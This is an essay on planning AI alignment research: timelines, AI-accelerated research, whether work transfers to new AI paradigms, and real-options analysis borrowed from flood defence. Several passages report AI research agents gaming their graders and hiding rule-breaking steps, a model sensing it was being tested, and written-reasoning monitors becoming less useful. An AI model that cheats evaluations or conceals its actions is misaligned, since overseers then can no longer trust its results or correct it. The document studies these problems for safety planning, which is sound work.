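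Even on Ord's timeline, 80% may be too high for a book whose effect depends on readers changing careers. Many people have told him that his earlier book, *The Precipice*, inspired them to work on the biggest risks. If a reader responds by starting a doctorate, the whole process, from starting the book to finishing the doctorate, takes nearly eleven years. The formula gives it a 54% chance of finishing in time with m = 12 and 16% with m = 4. Time estimates for influencing, recruiting or teaching people should include the time those people will need afterwards.

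### Whether AI assistance is a reason to wait

These lead times assume that people keep working at about their present speed. If AI soon makes research much faster, it may be better to start later. The newsletter One Useful Thing explains this with the "wait calculation" from space travel. Travellers who leave for Barnard's Star too early could arrive to find it settled by people who left much later in faster ships. The same reasoning applies to some very long computations, which finish sooner if people wait for better computers.

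Unlike space travelers, a research team can adopt better tools halfway through. Suppose a project would take ten years without AI, and that two years from now AI doubles the team's speed. A team that starts now does two years of work at the old speed and the remaining eight in four years, so it finishes six years from now. A team that waits for the tools finishes seven years from now. Waiting saves a year of salaries but reduces the chance of finishing in time from 71% to 67% with m = 12, or from 35% to 30% with m = 4. If AI made the team ten times as fast, waiting would save almost two thirds of the salaries and delay the result by only about ten weeks. The case for waiting is strong for work that AI can speed up this much.

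The largest speed-ups so far have come on problems where a computer can score the answer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which a weak AI model had to train a stronger one, much as humans may one day have to train systems smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model was no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and scored 0.23. Nine copies of the company's model Claude then worked on it for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and scored 0.97.

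When Anthropic tried the best method in training one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Its researchers had also deliberately chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation.

Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of problems, asking AI agents to reduce ten familiar failures in small models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the ten, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, so a funder could pay for many failed attempts by agents.

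AI's effect on the speed of less tidy work is harder to measure. In a trial by METR (2026), AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers by 20%. METR started a new trial with better tools in August 2025, but so many programmers refused to work without AI that it no longer trusts the results, which probably understate the benefit. AI's research judgement also seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment on difficult decisions from real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by the following April.

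Better judgement of that kind may not be enough for the hardest parts of alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point to tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a large set of related experiments shows that a new system is safe. If developers train AI researchers to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

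This argument is about future systems, and nobody has measured how large the effect will be, but there are already small signs of trouble. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs by their agents and caught cheating in 2.4% of them, and some of the agents had hidden the step that broke the rules. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, AI could finish the experiments in months while people still needed years to work out what to conclude from them.

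The same assistance also brings transformative AI closer. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's summary of its study in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

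In the formula, the chance of finishing in time depends only on the ratio of lead time to median wait, so it stays the same if AI halves both. But if the median wait falls from twelve years to six and a new field still takes ten years to build, the field's chance of being ready in time falls from 56% to 31%. Forecasters have already allowed for some of this acceleration in their medians, so planners shouldn't subtract all of it again. Even so, AI assistance is a reason to begin slow human work sooner and to put off programming and experiments that AI will soon do cheaply.

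### Leaving unfinished work for AI to continue

Some research may be worth starting even if people have no hope of finishing it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post, argues that AIs that later do research can use a half-developed line of work to decide what to pursue. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about which directions are promising. The argument concerns theoretical subjects such as decision theory, which human researchers may need decades to put to practical use.

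If this is right, the relevant lead time is how long people need to get the work ready for an AI to take over. Suppose a twenty-year programme needs three years to reach that stage. With a median wait of four years, the chance of reaching it in time is 59%, while the chance of finishing the whole programme is 3%. The AI would still have to do the rest, quickly and honestly, before anyone could use the result.

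Readers of the post raised several objections. One thought that short timelines still make such research about a tenth as useful, because the same people could be working on present systems or on policy. Human researchers may also be heading in the wrong direction, and their notes could entrench the mistake. Somebody also has to assign the work to the models. Outside researchers can do this themselves if AI companies go on selling access, but if the companies keep their best models and most of their computing power to themselves, researchers will have to persuade the companies' leaders that an unfinished theory is worth continuing.

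Chen and colleagues tested part of the idea. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's proposal and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others, and the human proposals did not improve the results. This is weak evidence against the post's argument, because every run began with a review of existing research, so all the agents benefited from earlier human work. The proposals also came from hours of thought about problems that already had good benchmarks, while the post is about years of thought on problems that have none.

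Human direction may matter more where there is no benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among the tasks that people find hard to supervise, so leaving it entirely to AI would be risky. In the technical account of its April experiment, Anthropic reports that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations, the tests that show whether an idea has worked. Researchers who want to leave something useful for later AI may therefore do more good by working out how to recognise a solution than by proposing more candidates. That will be hardest in abstract subjects such as decision theory, where it is difficult even to describe a test of success.

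## Judging whether work will survive a change in how AI is built

Research finished in time may still be of little use if developers are by then building AI in another way. Today's dominant approach, or paradigm, is to train a large neural network on text and then by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. A project's transfer is the share of its value that would remain if developers built transformative AI differently. Guessing the paradigm wrong is one form of what Ord calls nearsightedness, and a long wait makes it more likely because a new paradigm has more time to appear.

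Some projects study features specific to the current way of building AI. For example, a team might map how a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, recalls a fact, but the next design may not contain that mechanism. Other projects use methods that depend on how current AI is built, such as monitoring that relies on written reasoning.

A dependence on how AI is built is easier to overlook when it is in the threat model, the assumptions about who or what would do harm and how. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach, which includes safeguards to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. They point out that this assumes the capabilities will arise in advanced models from centralised developers. If a criminal could get the same capability by combining several easily copied parts,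 safeguards on any one part would achieve little.

### What became of five older lines of research

Alignment researchers have already been through one such change. In the 2010s many of them expected advanced AI to come from agents that learn by trial and error, like the programs that mastered Go and Atari games. Most now work on language models, which get much of their ability from predicting human text. Five lines of work that began before 2020 fared very differently through this change.

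Learning from human preferences survived the change best. It requires a system that learns from rewards and people who can tell which of two attempts is better. Neither requirement depends on whether the system controls a robot or writes text, so the method needed few changes when it moved to language models. It is still a standard part of training in 2026, often with an AI in place of the human judges. Its role has changed, though. The simulated robots in the early tests started with no skills, so people's preferences had to shape everything they did, whereas a language model has already learned a wide range of behaviour from human writing, and preference training mostly selects from it.

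Research on badly designed rewards went out of fashion and came back. Its classic examples come from games, such as a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI that would learn like the brain, recalls in *Foom & Doom 2* that people treated this worry almost as a joke after ChatGPT appeared, because a chatbot asked to help make paperclips just helps. Then developers began training language models on tasks that a computer can grade, and models learned to cheat the grading. Anthropic saw the same thing in its April test of automated research. One of the AI systems doing the research noticed that the most common answer to mathematics problems was usually right, so it bypassed the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer every time.

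Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people supervise systems that they could not judge alone. In a 2018 proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. The first experiments used pictures of handwritten digits, but language models suit the idea much better because they can argue in words. Shah and colleagues put amplified oversight at the centre of their plan, yet Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that researchers had discussed it mostly in theory. A line of work can therefore suit a new way of building AI better than the old one and still be little used for years.

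Early interpretability researchers mostly studied networks that classify images, and found units that respond to particular shapes or objects. They assumed that a trained network breaks down into parts people can understand. That assumption could hold for any neural network, so researchers kept looking for such parts when they moved to language models, but they had to remake most of their detailed maps and tools.

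Interpretability teams at two of the largest AI companies have since moved away from the aim as well. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems whose solutions it could test on today's models. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one of his main influences was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model knew it was being tested. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours research likely to help within 6 to 18 months. As of 2026, Anthropic regularly uses interpretability to investigate why a model misbehaved. Lindsey's main reason for the change is that current safety work needs the help, which doesn't show that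 the older aim was a mistake.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how idealised agents should make decisions, reason about themselves, or assign probabilities to statements they cannot yet prove. Its researchers assumed that any sufficiently advanced AI would resemble such an agent, so their theorems would apply however developers built it. It was the most general of the five and had the least influence on how companies train and test language models. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known organisation in the field, made policy and public communication its priorities. Defenders can reply that the theory is about systems far more capable than today's, so it has not yet been properly tested.

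Simple methods and descriptions of problems survived the change better than detailed findings, and aiming for generality did not guarantee that work would be useful. But five famous cases are a small sample, and they leave out work that was forgotten.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will remain the main route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future. They think powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030, so they favour methods that developers could add to today's training process at short notice. They are unsure whether other approaches, which might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, would be ready in time.

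Shah and colleagues give two main reasons to expect the current paradigm to last. The first is that it still has room to grow. The computation used in the largest training runs has increased about fourfold a year since 2010, better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, and both trends could plausibly continue to 2030. The second is that other approaches would start far behind. Companies have bought chips and trained engineers for the current one, and Shah and colleagues see no mature alternative that shows similar promise.

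They acknowledge that if the current paradigm stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, though there would also be much less danger. If another paradigm replaced it, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink the whole approach. Their evidence covers only the five years to 2030, which matters to anyone preparing for a wait of decades. They chose that horizon because nobody can make well-informed estimates much beyond it.

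DeepMind's definition of the paradigm is also very broad. It covers systems that use large amounts of computation and data for learning and search, which includes game-playing programs as well as chatbots. Developers could therefore replace language models with something very different, and DeepMind's assumption would still technically hold. It is more useful to judge a project by which features of today's systems it needs.

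### The case for expecting a different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. He expects language models to fall short and a "brain-like" AI to overtake them. His main evidence is the human brain, which has a single design simple enough to fit in the genome. Humans used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved for. Some learning algorithm can evidently do this, and he thinks people will find it. For safety purposes, he expects the algorithm to have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari by reinforcement learning, than with a language model.

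He thinks much of today's alignment work would then fail. Preference training works on language models because it gently favours some of the behaviours they learned from people, and developers often penalise a model for moving too far from what it learned. A brain-like system would start with no such behaviours. Rewards would have to produce all of its behaviour, and he thinks such strong pressure from rewards would teach it to avoid being caught instead of to behave well.

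Amplified oversight would also work less well, because a brain-like system would keep learning while it worked. If it had spent six months planning a new company, every decision would rest on what it had learned, and a weaker AI could not check even one of those decisions without repeating most of the work. But reward design would become central again. Programmers would have to write the reward in code, and Byrnes says nobody knows what to write.

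He guesses that training such a system to human level would take about one gaming graphics card, which would make it very hard to regulate AI by monitoring large data centres. He thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but that the step from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence might take two years at most. He therefore wants alignment methods and test procedures ready before the new paradigm looks important.

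The weakest part of this case is the premise that language models will never reach superintelligence. Byrnes doesn't defend it, and he expects events to settle it soon. He also predicted that language models would remain everyday research aids, comparable to programming software, which looks doubtful now that METR tentatively credits AI with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. His speed estimates are also open to question, because a new kind of AI might start out weak and work alongside language models for years, giving researchers time to study it. Byrnes replies that anything able to hold it back from superintelligence would also stop it being useful, but he has no example of such a system.

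His argument about rewards is stronger because it doesn't depend on when brain-like AI arrives, or on language models failing. He points out that language models could develop some of the same problems if developers rely more on reinforcement learning and less on human text. Work on reward design could therefore be useful whether advanced AI is brain-like or built from language models.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that needing a new paradigm might not delay advanced AI much, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to expect a long wait. Its reasons are that companies already own enough computing power to scale up a new idea quickly and have other approaches to try if language models stop improving. A new paradigm might then carry on from where the old one stopped. If that is right, even a planner who expects advanced AI within ten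 years should care whether alignment work transfers to a new paradigm.

### Whether methods carry over from one model to the next

Safety results can change between two models of the same family, even without a change of paradigm. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared how eight releases from four families responded to harmful requests, with and without images. From one generation to the next, the success rate of these attacks rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude remained the safest family by expected harm. Among the GPT models, text-only attacks became slightly less successful, while attacks that included images became 18% more successful. These figures are a good reason to repeat the tests on every new model, though they don't prove that any particular method stopped working, because developers may have changed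 their safety training between releases.

Anthropic's April experiment gives more direct evidence about methods. On new kinds of task, the best technique scored 0.94 out of 1 for mathematics but only 0.47 for coding. The second-best scored 0.75 for mathematics but made coding performance worse. Anthropic thinks the AI researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, which may also be why the best technique did so little for a production model.

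Anthropic reported better results later, in August. The techniques found by Chen and colleagues' agents still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on. Anthropic also used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to improve the safety of an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, nearly as much as the 72% closed in the version Anthropic released. Nobody tested whether such fixes last through extensive further training on other tasks.

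In the Opus test, the AI searched for a new fix on the model itself, so mainly the research procedure carried over. If AI can repeat a search in 60 hours, it matters less whether each fix works on the next model. The tests that tell a good fix from a bad one do have to keep working, because developers could not rerun the search without them.

A method can lose much of its value even while the paradigm stays the same. For example, monitoring models' written reasoning is getting harder. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

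### A test for a proposal

A funder can ask applicants to do the following.

1. List what the project needs from the AI system. It might need the system to write out its reasoning, to be a transformer, to stop learning before release, or to require a large data centre.
2. Say which results would hold for a system that is not a language model. Where possible, they should try the method on a small agent trained by reinforcement learning from scratch. Success on a toy agent would be only weak evidence of transfer, but the trial is cheap and a failure would be informative.
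3. List the people, software and tests that could move to another paradigm, and how much retraining or rebuilding they would need.
4. Divide the project's value between results, tools and people, estimate how much of each would remain, and add up the total.

Take a proposal for a tool that finds hidden aims in transformers. Suppose reviewers attribute 50% of its value to the results, 20% to software and tests, and 30% to the people it trains. In a brain-like paradigm they expect to keep 10% of the results, 40% of the software and tests, and 80% of the people's usefulness. The transfer is then

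0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.37, or 37%.

These shares are guesses, and two reviewers may well disagree about them. But the reviewers can at least see whether they disagree about the science or about how easily researchers switch to a different research subject.

We also need to estimate how likely such a change is. The Astral Codex Ten post describes the history of AI as a family tree and considers how recent an ancestor advanced AI would share with today's language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects advanced AI to use deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. The post estimates timing with a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If the last advance of a given size came T years ago, the chance of another within n years is n/(n + T). Transformers date from 2017, so the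 rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

The table applies the same rule to longer waits.

| What the project needs | Since | Example | Similar advance within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length in writing | 2024 | Monitoring the written reasoning | 83% | 91% |
| Transformers | 2017 | Mapping how a transformer recalls facts | 53% | 69% |
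| Deep learning | 2010 | Reading a network's internal activity for signs of deception | 38% | 56% |

The percentages are crude because they depend on which advances someone counts, and a new advance may add to the old design without replacing it, as training models to reason did with transformers. They could also be too low, since there are far more AI researchers now, and AI helps them. Someone planning for the case where transformative AI takes decades should probably raise them. If it still hasn't arrived in twenty years, language models were probably not enough, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development.

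If q is the chance that the paradigm changes before anyone needs the work, the project keeps on average a share of its value equal to

1 − q × (1 − transfer).

The transformer tool would keep 67% of its usefulness over ten years. A project on containing untrusted AI systems might have a transfer of 80%, since much of it concerns passwords, permissions and network access, and would keep 89%. Over ten years, the containment project is therefore the better choice if it is at least three-quarters as useful as the tool under today's paradigm. That threshold is about 92% over two years and about two-thirds over twenty, so transfer hardly affects the choice if the work will be needed soon, but matters more the longer the wait.

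### Work that is too specific and work that is too general

Researchers who study today's models often reply that their work trains people and reveals problems even if its results stop applying. The history of reward design supports this, since each time a language model cheats its grader, researchers get a new example of a problem that could reappear in very different systems. Shah and colleagues add that safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise, and experiments on real systems are the best way to find out.

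The calculation already counts the training of researchers, and almost any research project trains people. This benefit favours the transformer tool only if the same researchers would have learned less elsewhere. Researchers can also carry over habits that don't fit a new kind of AI. Byrnes complains that people who work on language models assume training ends before release, and so worry about the wrong failures in a system that never stops learning. If researchers would need years to unlearn such assumptions, the estimate that they keep 80% of their usefulness may be optimistic.

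The opposite danger is work too general to help with anything. Shah and colleagues consider it infeasible to plan effective safeguards without at least a basic model of how developers will build AI, and the small influence of agent foundations on current practice fits that view. The value of generality is also limited. Over twenty years, a project with perfect transfer would be worth about 1.8 times as much as one that is equally useful today and has a transfer of 37%, which could not make up for being ten times less useful to begin with.

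Byrnes avoids both problems by preparing for one specific alternative. His research has a definite object because he can study real brains now. Since most of its value would come from a paradigm that doesn't yet exist, its transfer could be far above 100%. A funder should estimate such a project's value separately under each paradigm, then weight each estimate by the chance of that particular paradigm, rather than the chance that any new paradigm arrives.

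Suppose the chance of brain-like AI is 15%, and the transformer tool is worth 100 under today's paradigm and about 91 on average across both. To match that average, a project on brain-like rewards that is worth only 10 under today's paradigm would need to be worth nearly 550 if AI is brain-like. That is demanding, but it may be achievable if, as Byrnes estimates, fewer than one in twenty people in the field are preparing for anything other than language models.

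## Deciding whether to start now, wait or start small

Some doubts about a research proposal will lessen over time whether or not anyone funds it. In a few years it may be clear whether developers are moving to brain-like systems, or whether their models still reason in words that people can read. A funder could wait until then, but the work might start too late to be useful. Economists have studied this kind of choice for fifty years and now call it a problem of real options. A real option is the ability, but not the obligation, to make or expand an investment later, when more information is available.

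### What waiting is worth

The theory began with conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that its owner could develop now or later. The owner can't undo development and doesn't yet know how valuable the untouched land is. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors whichever has the larger average benefit, developing the land or preserving it, but leaves out what the owner could learn by waiting. Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year.

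The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. If the forest contains something precious, such as useful genetic information, keeping it permanently is worth 320. If it doesn't, keeping it is worth only 60. Keeping it for now and farming it later is worth 140 either way. At even odds, an owner who had to commit today to keeping the forest permanently would get 190 on average. An owner who could find out what the forest contains before deciding would get 320 or 140, an average of 230. Clearing the forest now should therefore have to be worth more than 230, rather than 190, to be justified.

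The difference of 40 is the option value, what it is worth to be able to choose later with better information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general form. If A and B are the uncertain benefits of two actions, and E stands for an average over everything that might happen, then

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

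The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing the action that looks better on average today. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see how prices change before it commits. Dixit and Pindyck call this loss "an opportunity cost that must be included" in the cost of the investment. A project can therefore be worth postponing even if it is profitable on average. Fisher, who co-wrote the 1974 paper, showed that the two theories are formally equivalent.

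Waiting has this value only if the choice is hard to reverse and the wait brings information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the 1974 argument assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the owner did. Some information about AI does arrive that way, since a funder who does nothing will still find out which designs developers adopt. But nobody will find out whether a new inspection tool works until somebody builds it, so funders can't all wait for the answer.

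Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD makes this point about global warming. A government can't recover money it has spent on cutting emissions, but it also can't easily reverse the warming that happens while it waits. An alignment funder can lose money by starting too soon, but can also lose years of work by starting too late, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to wait.

### How a small start creates a choice

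*Accounting for the effects of climate change* (2025), guidance from the British environment department, Defra, shows how a small early investment can help. A town must decide whether to build a flood wall before it knows how severe climate change will be. A standard wall costs 100 and prevents damage worth 170 if the effects are severe, but is useless if they are mild. If mild and severe effects are equally likely, the wall loses 15 on average, so the town shouldn't build it. The town can instead spend 60 on groundworks now and another 50 to complete the wall later if the effects turn out to be severe.

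Defra values this upgradeable wall at +5, but the correct figure is zero. If the effects are severe, the town gains 170 − 60 − 50 = 60, not the 70 in Defra's calculation. The flexible wall still beats the standard one by 15, even though it costs more to complete, but on Defra's stated costs it is no better than building nothing.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses a similar choice for companies, which can deploy AI throughout the business, run a small pilot, or wait for better models. In this analysis, a pilot brings in no revenue but teaches the company how to use AI, which makes a later deployment more profitable. Piloting is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of that learning exceeds the pilot's cost. Greater uncertainty about future AI raises the value of both waiting and piloting, because the company can still decide not to deploy.

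What a company learns must also remain useful when the AI model changes. A company that learns how to judge an AI's output can use that knowledge with the next system, while one that has only built a polished demonstration on today's model may have to start again. Tewari, an investor in AI companies, uses invented numbers and has not tested the theory on real firms. But the same condition applies to alignment, where a small team is a good first step only if enough of what it learns will apply to later systems. Governments can use the same reasoning to prepare powers they may never need, an approach to AI policy known as "radical optionality".

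### An example with a core team

Suppose a funder is considering a $100 million programme to inspect AI systems that reason without words. The funder judges that finishing the programme in time would be worth $300 million if developers switch to such systems and nothing if they don't. The funder puts the chance of a switch at 30% and expects to know in a few years whether it will happen. These numbers are invented.

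If the funder starts the whole programme now, it will certainly finish in time. If the funder waits for the answer, the chance of finishing in time falls to 40%. The funder could also spend $10 million now on a core team, which would build test systems, train a few people and plan the rest of the work. The chance would then be 80%, but the full programme would still cost $100 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

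| Choice now | If developers switch (30%) | If they don't (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in full | 300 − 100 = 200 | −100 | −10 |
| Wait for the answer | 0.4 × 300 − 100 = 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Pay for a core team | 0.8 × 300 − 100 − 10 = 130 | −10 | 32 |

If the only choices were to start in full or never start, as in an ordinary analysis, the programme would not be worthwhile. It becomes slightly worthwhile if it can start later, and starting with just the core team is worth more than five times as much as waiting.

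The best choice depends on the probability of a switch, p. The average values are

- start in full: 300p − 100
- wait: 20p
- core team: 140p − 10

Waiting and paying for a core team are equally good when 20p = 140p − 10, which gives p = 8.3%. A core team and a full start are equally good when 140p − 10 = 300p − 100, which gives p = 56%. The funder should wait if the chance of a switch is below 8.3%, pay for a core team if it is between 8.3% and 56%, and start in full if it is above 56%.

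If hiring only a core team were not an option, the funder should start in full at any probability above 36%. With that option, starting small is better in some cases where the funder would otherwise start in full, as well as in some where it would otherwise wait. At 50%, for example, waiting is worth 10 and starting in full is worth 50, but the core team is worth 60.

The core team is such a good investment here because it doubles the chance of finishing in time. At a 30% chance of a switch, it would be worth funding even if it cost nearly $36 million. It costs $10 million, so it only has to raise the chance of finishing from 40% to a little over 51% to be worth the money. A team that trained the programme's future leaders could easily do that, because training is among the slowest steps, but a team that only wrote reports might not.

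The result is more sensitive to what the finished programme is worth. If success were worth $200 million instead of $300 million, the core team's value would fall from $32 million to $8 million. Waiting would be worth nothing, because a 40% chance of gaining $200 million doesn't justify spending $100 million. The OECD reports a similar finding from Costa Rica's tropical forests. Option value strengthened the case for conservation there, but it mattered considerably less than how the researchers valued the forests' other benefits, including those to the rest of the world. Alignment funders may also gain more from better estimating what a programme would achieve than from modelling in more detail when to start it.

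The example also assumes that a full start commits the whole $100 million. If the funder could instead pay in instalments and cancel after spending $40 million, by which time it would know the answer, starting in full would be worth 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 40 = 32, the same as the core team. A funder unsure whether to start small should first find out how much it would cost to stop a larger programme early.

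Stopping can be harder than this example suggests. The funder has to close the core team 70% of the time, when its members may have moved house for the job and will probably have good ideas about what to do next. If the funder went on to the full programme whatever the answer, it would lose $38 million on average. Tewari recommends deciding beforehand what would lead to full deployment and what would end the pilot, since a pilot can otherwise become a permanent expense.

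### Real options in flood defence

Kim, Nicholls and colleagues did these calculations with more realistic data for Lymington, a town on England's south coast that has flooded several times. In *An assessment of the optimum timing of coastal flood adaptation*, they asked when the town should raise its sea defences to 3.5 metres, at a cost of £64.2 million. For each of five scenarios of sea-level rise, they simulated floods with the old and new defences and compared the value of building in 2016 with that of building in the best year.

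| Sea-level rise | Best year to build | Net value if built in 2016 | Net value if built in the best year | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historic trend | 2083 | −£14.5m | £1.1m | £15.6m |
| Low | 2033 | £13.9m | £17.8m | £3.9m |
| Medium | 2029 | £23.2m | £25.5m | £2.3m |
| High | 2025 | £35.3m | £36.5m | £1.2m |
| Extreme | 2016 | £158.0m | £158.0m | None |

Waiting helped most where the danger grew slowly, turning a loss into a small profit. In the high scenario, it added only about 3% to the project's value. In the extreme scenario, the project was worth far more than in any other, and its value fell quickly with each year of delay. If the planners didn't know which scenario they were in, they would risk losing much more by waiting when they should have built than by building a few years too early.

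In every scenario except the extreme one, the best time to build came when the sea had risen 13 to 14 cm above its 1990 level, so planners could watch the sea instead of guessing which scenario would occur. But this rule worked only up to a rise of about 4.9 mm a year. Above that rate, it was best to build at once. Kim and colleagues also left out construction time, and they warn that an acceleration in sea-level rise might take decades to detect. Alignment work normally involves fast change and slow construction, so a funder following a rule of this kind would have to act much earlier.

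Better evidence for starting small comes from Thamesmead, a district of London on the Thames. Woodward, Kapelan and Gouldby (2013), in *Adaptive flood risk management under climate change uncertainty using real options*, used a computer to search for good flood defence plans covering a hundred years, with one chance to change the plan after fifty. One plan put off widening and raising the defences until more was known. Another widened the foundations of some defences at the start, so that engineers could easily build higher if the sea rose by more than 37 cm, and raised some of them immediately. The two plans prevented about the same amount of damage, but the one with wider foundations cost 56% less.

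Woodward and colleagues also compared flexible plans with fixed ones across 1,000 possible futures. In one pair, the flexible plan cost 13% more but prevented 29% more damage and had a 29% higher net value. In another pair with almost equal costs, the flexible plan's net value was only 9% higher. The researchers altered some of the data, so the figures don't describe the real risk in Thamesmead.

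The comparison probably also overstates the advantage of the flexible plans. The computer had designed the fixed plans for a single future, the middle of the high-emissions scenario, so they unsurprisingly did worse when tested on a thousand others. Kwakkel (2020), in *Is real options analysis fit for purpose in supporting climate adaptation planning*, describes this as a general problem. Analysts have to compare a flexible plan with one that lacks the flexibility, and which one they choose can greatly change the option value. A fixed plan designed to cope with many futures might have narrowed the gap.

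Flood planners seldom use real options analysis. Kind, Baayen and Botzen (2018), in *Benefits and limitations of real options analysis*, applied it to an entire branch of a Dutch river and found it complex and dependent on subjective choices, such as which uncertainties to include and how to reduce them to a manageable set of scenarios. Their simpler rule is that planners should design for high scenarios when a measure has large fixed costs and few alternatives, and can use lower scenarios when they will be able to add other measures later. By that rule, an alignment funder should prepare for advanced AI to arrive early when funding work that would be hard to expand quickly, such as founding a research institute. The funder can take more risk with work that is easier to expand later, such as buying computing time.

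### When nobody can agree on the probabilities

Every calculation so far has needed a probability, but Woodward and colleagues had no official odds for their three emissions scenarios, so they treated the three as equally likely. Kwakkel calls such probabilities "meaningless" over the long periods that climate planners consider, and concludes that the method is unsuitable for climate adaptation. CoastAdapt's *Real options for coastal adaptation*, an Australian guide, likewise says that the method assumes uncertainty that may resolve with time, rather than deep uncertainty.

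Kwakkel also objects that an average over several scenarios may not match the outcome in any of them. The core team's value of $32 million is such an average. The funder would gain $190 million 24% of the time, lose $10 million 70% of the time, and lose $110 million 6% of the time, when developers switch but the programme finishes too late. A foundation with dozens of projects can reasonably use the average, since its gains and losses will partly cancel out. This reason is much weaker if the loss is a catastrophe that would end all its projects together.

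These objections are strong against reporting an option value as if it were a measurement, but weaker against using the thresholds. The core team is the best choice whether the chance of a switch is 15% or 45%, so colleagues who disagree that widely could still approve the same first grant. But they would need to agree roughly on the chances of finishing in time, which depend on the same disputed forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. The thresholds are most useful if the funder recalculates them with several sets of assumptions and looks for a choice that rarely comes out badly.

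### When the answer is late or wrong

In the example, the funder gets a clear answer while there is still time to use it. *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* criticises an earlier official version of the flood-wall example for the same simplification, because the planners know when they will learn the answer and all the uncertainty disappears at that point.

If the answer comes late, waiting loses its value before a small start does. Waiting is worth nothing once the chance of finishing in time falls below one third, because a programme that costs 100 then brings in less than 100 on average. The core team is worth its cost as long as the chance of finishing in time with the team in place stays above about 44%. A team that keeps the chance well above that level gives the funder some protection against a late answer.

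The answer may never come, because developers might keep their designs secret or use several at once. If the funder would drop the programme in that case, the core team is better than waiting only when the chance of getting an answer is at least 28%.

Mistaken answers can greatly reduce the value of both waiting and keeping a core team. Suppose the evidence is right 80% of the time, whether or not developers have switched. When it indicates a switch, the chance that one has happened is only 63%, because a switch was unlikely to begin with. For a funder who had only waited, a programme with a 40% chance of finishing in time would no longer be worth starting, so the value of waiting falls from 6 to zero. The core team's value falls from 32 to 9.6. The core team is still the best of the three options, but a funder might do better to spend some of the money on finding out sooner and more reliably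 what developers are doing.

### When rivals make it costly to wait

A company that holds back an AI system to make it safer may lose its lead to a rival. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two such rivals racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if its system is aligned, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is misaligned.

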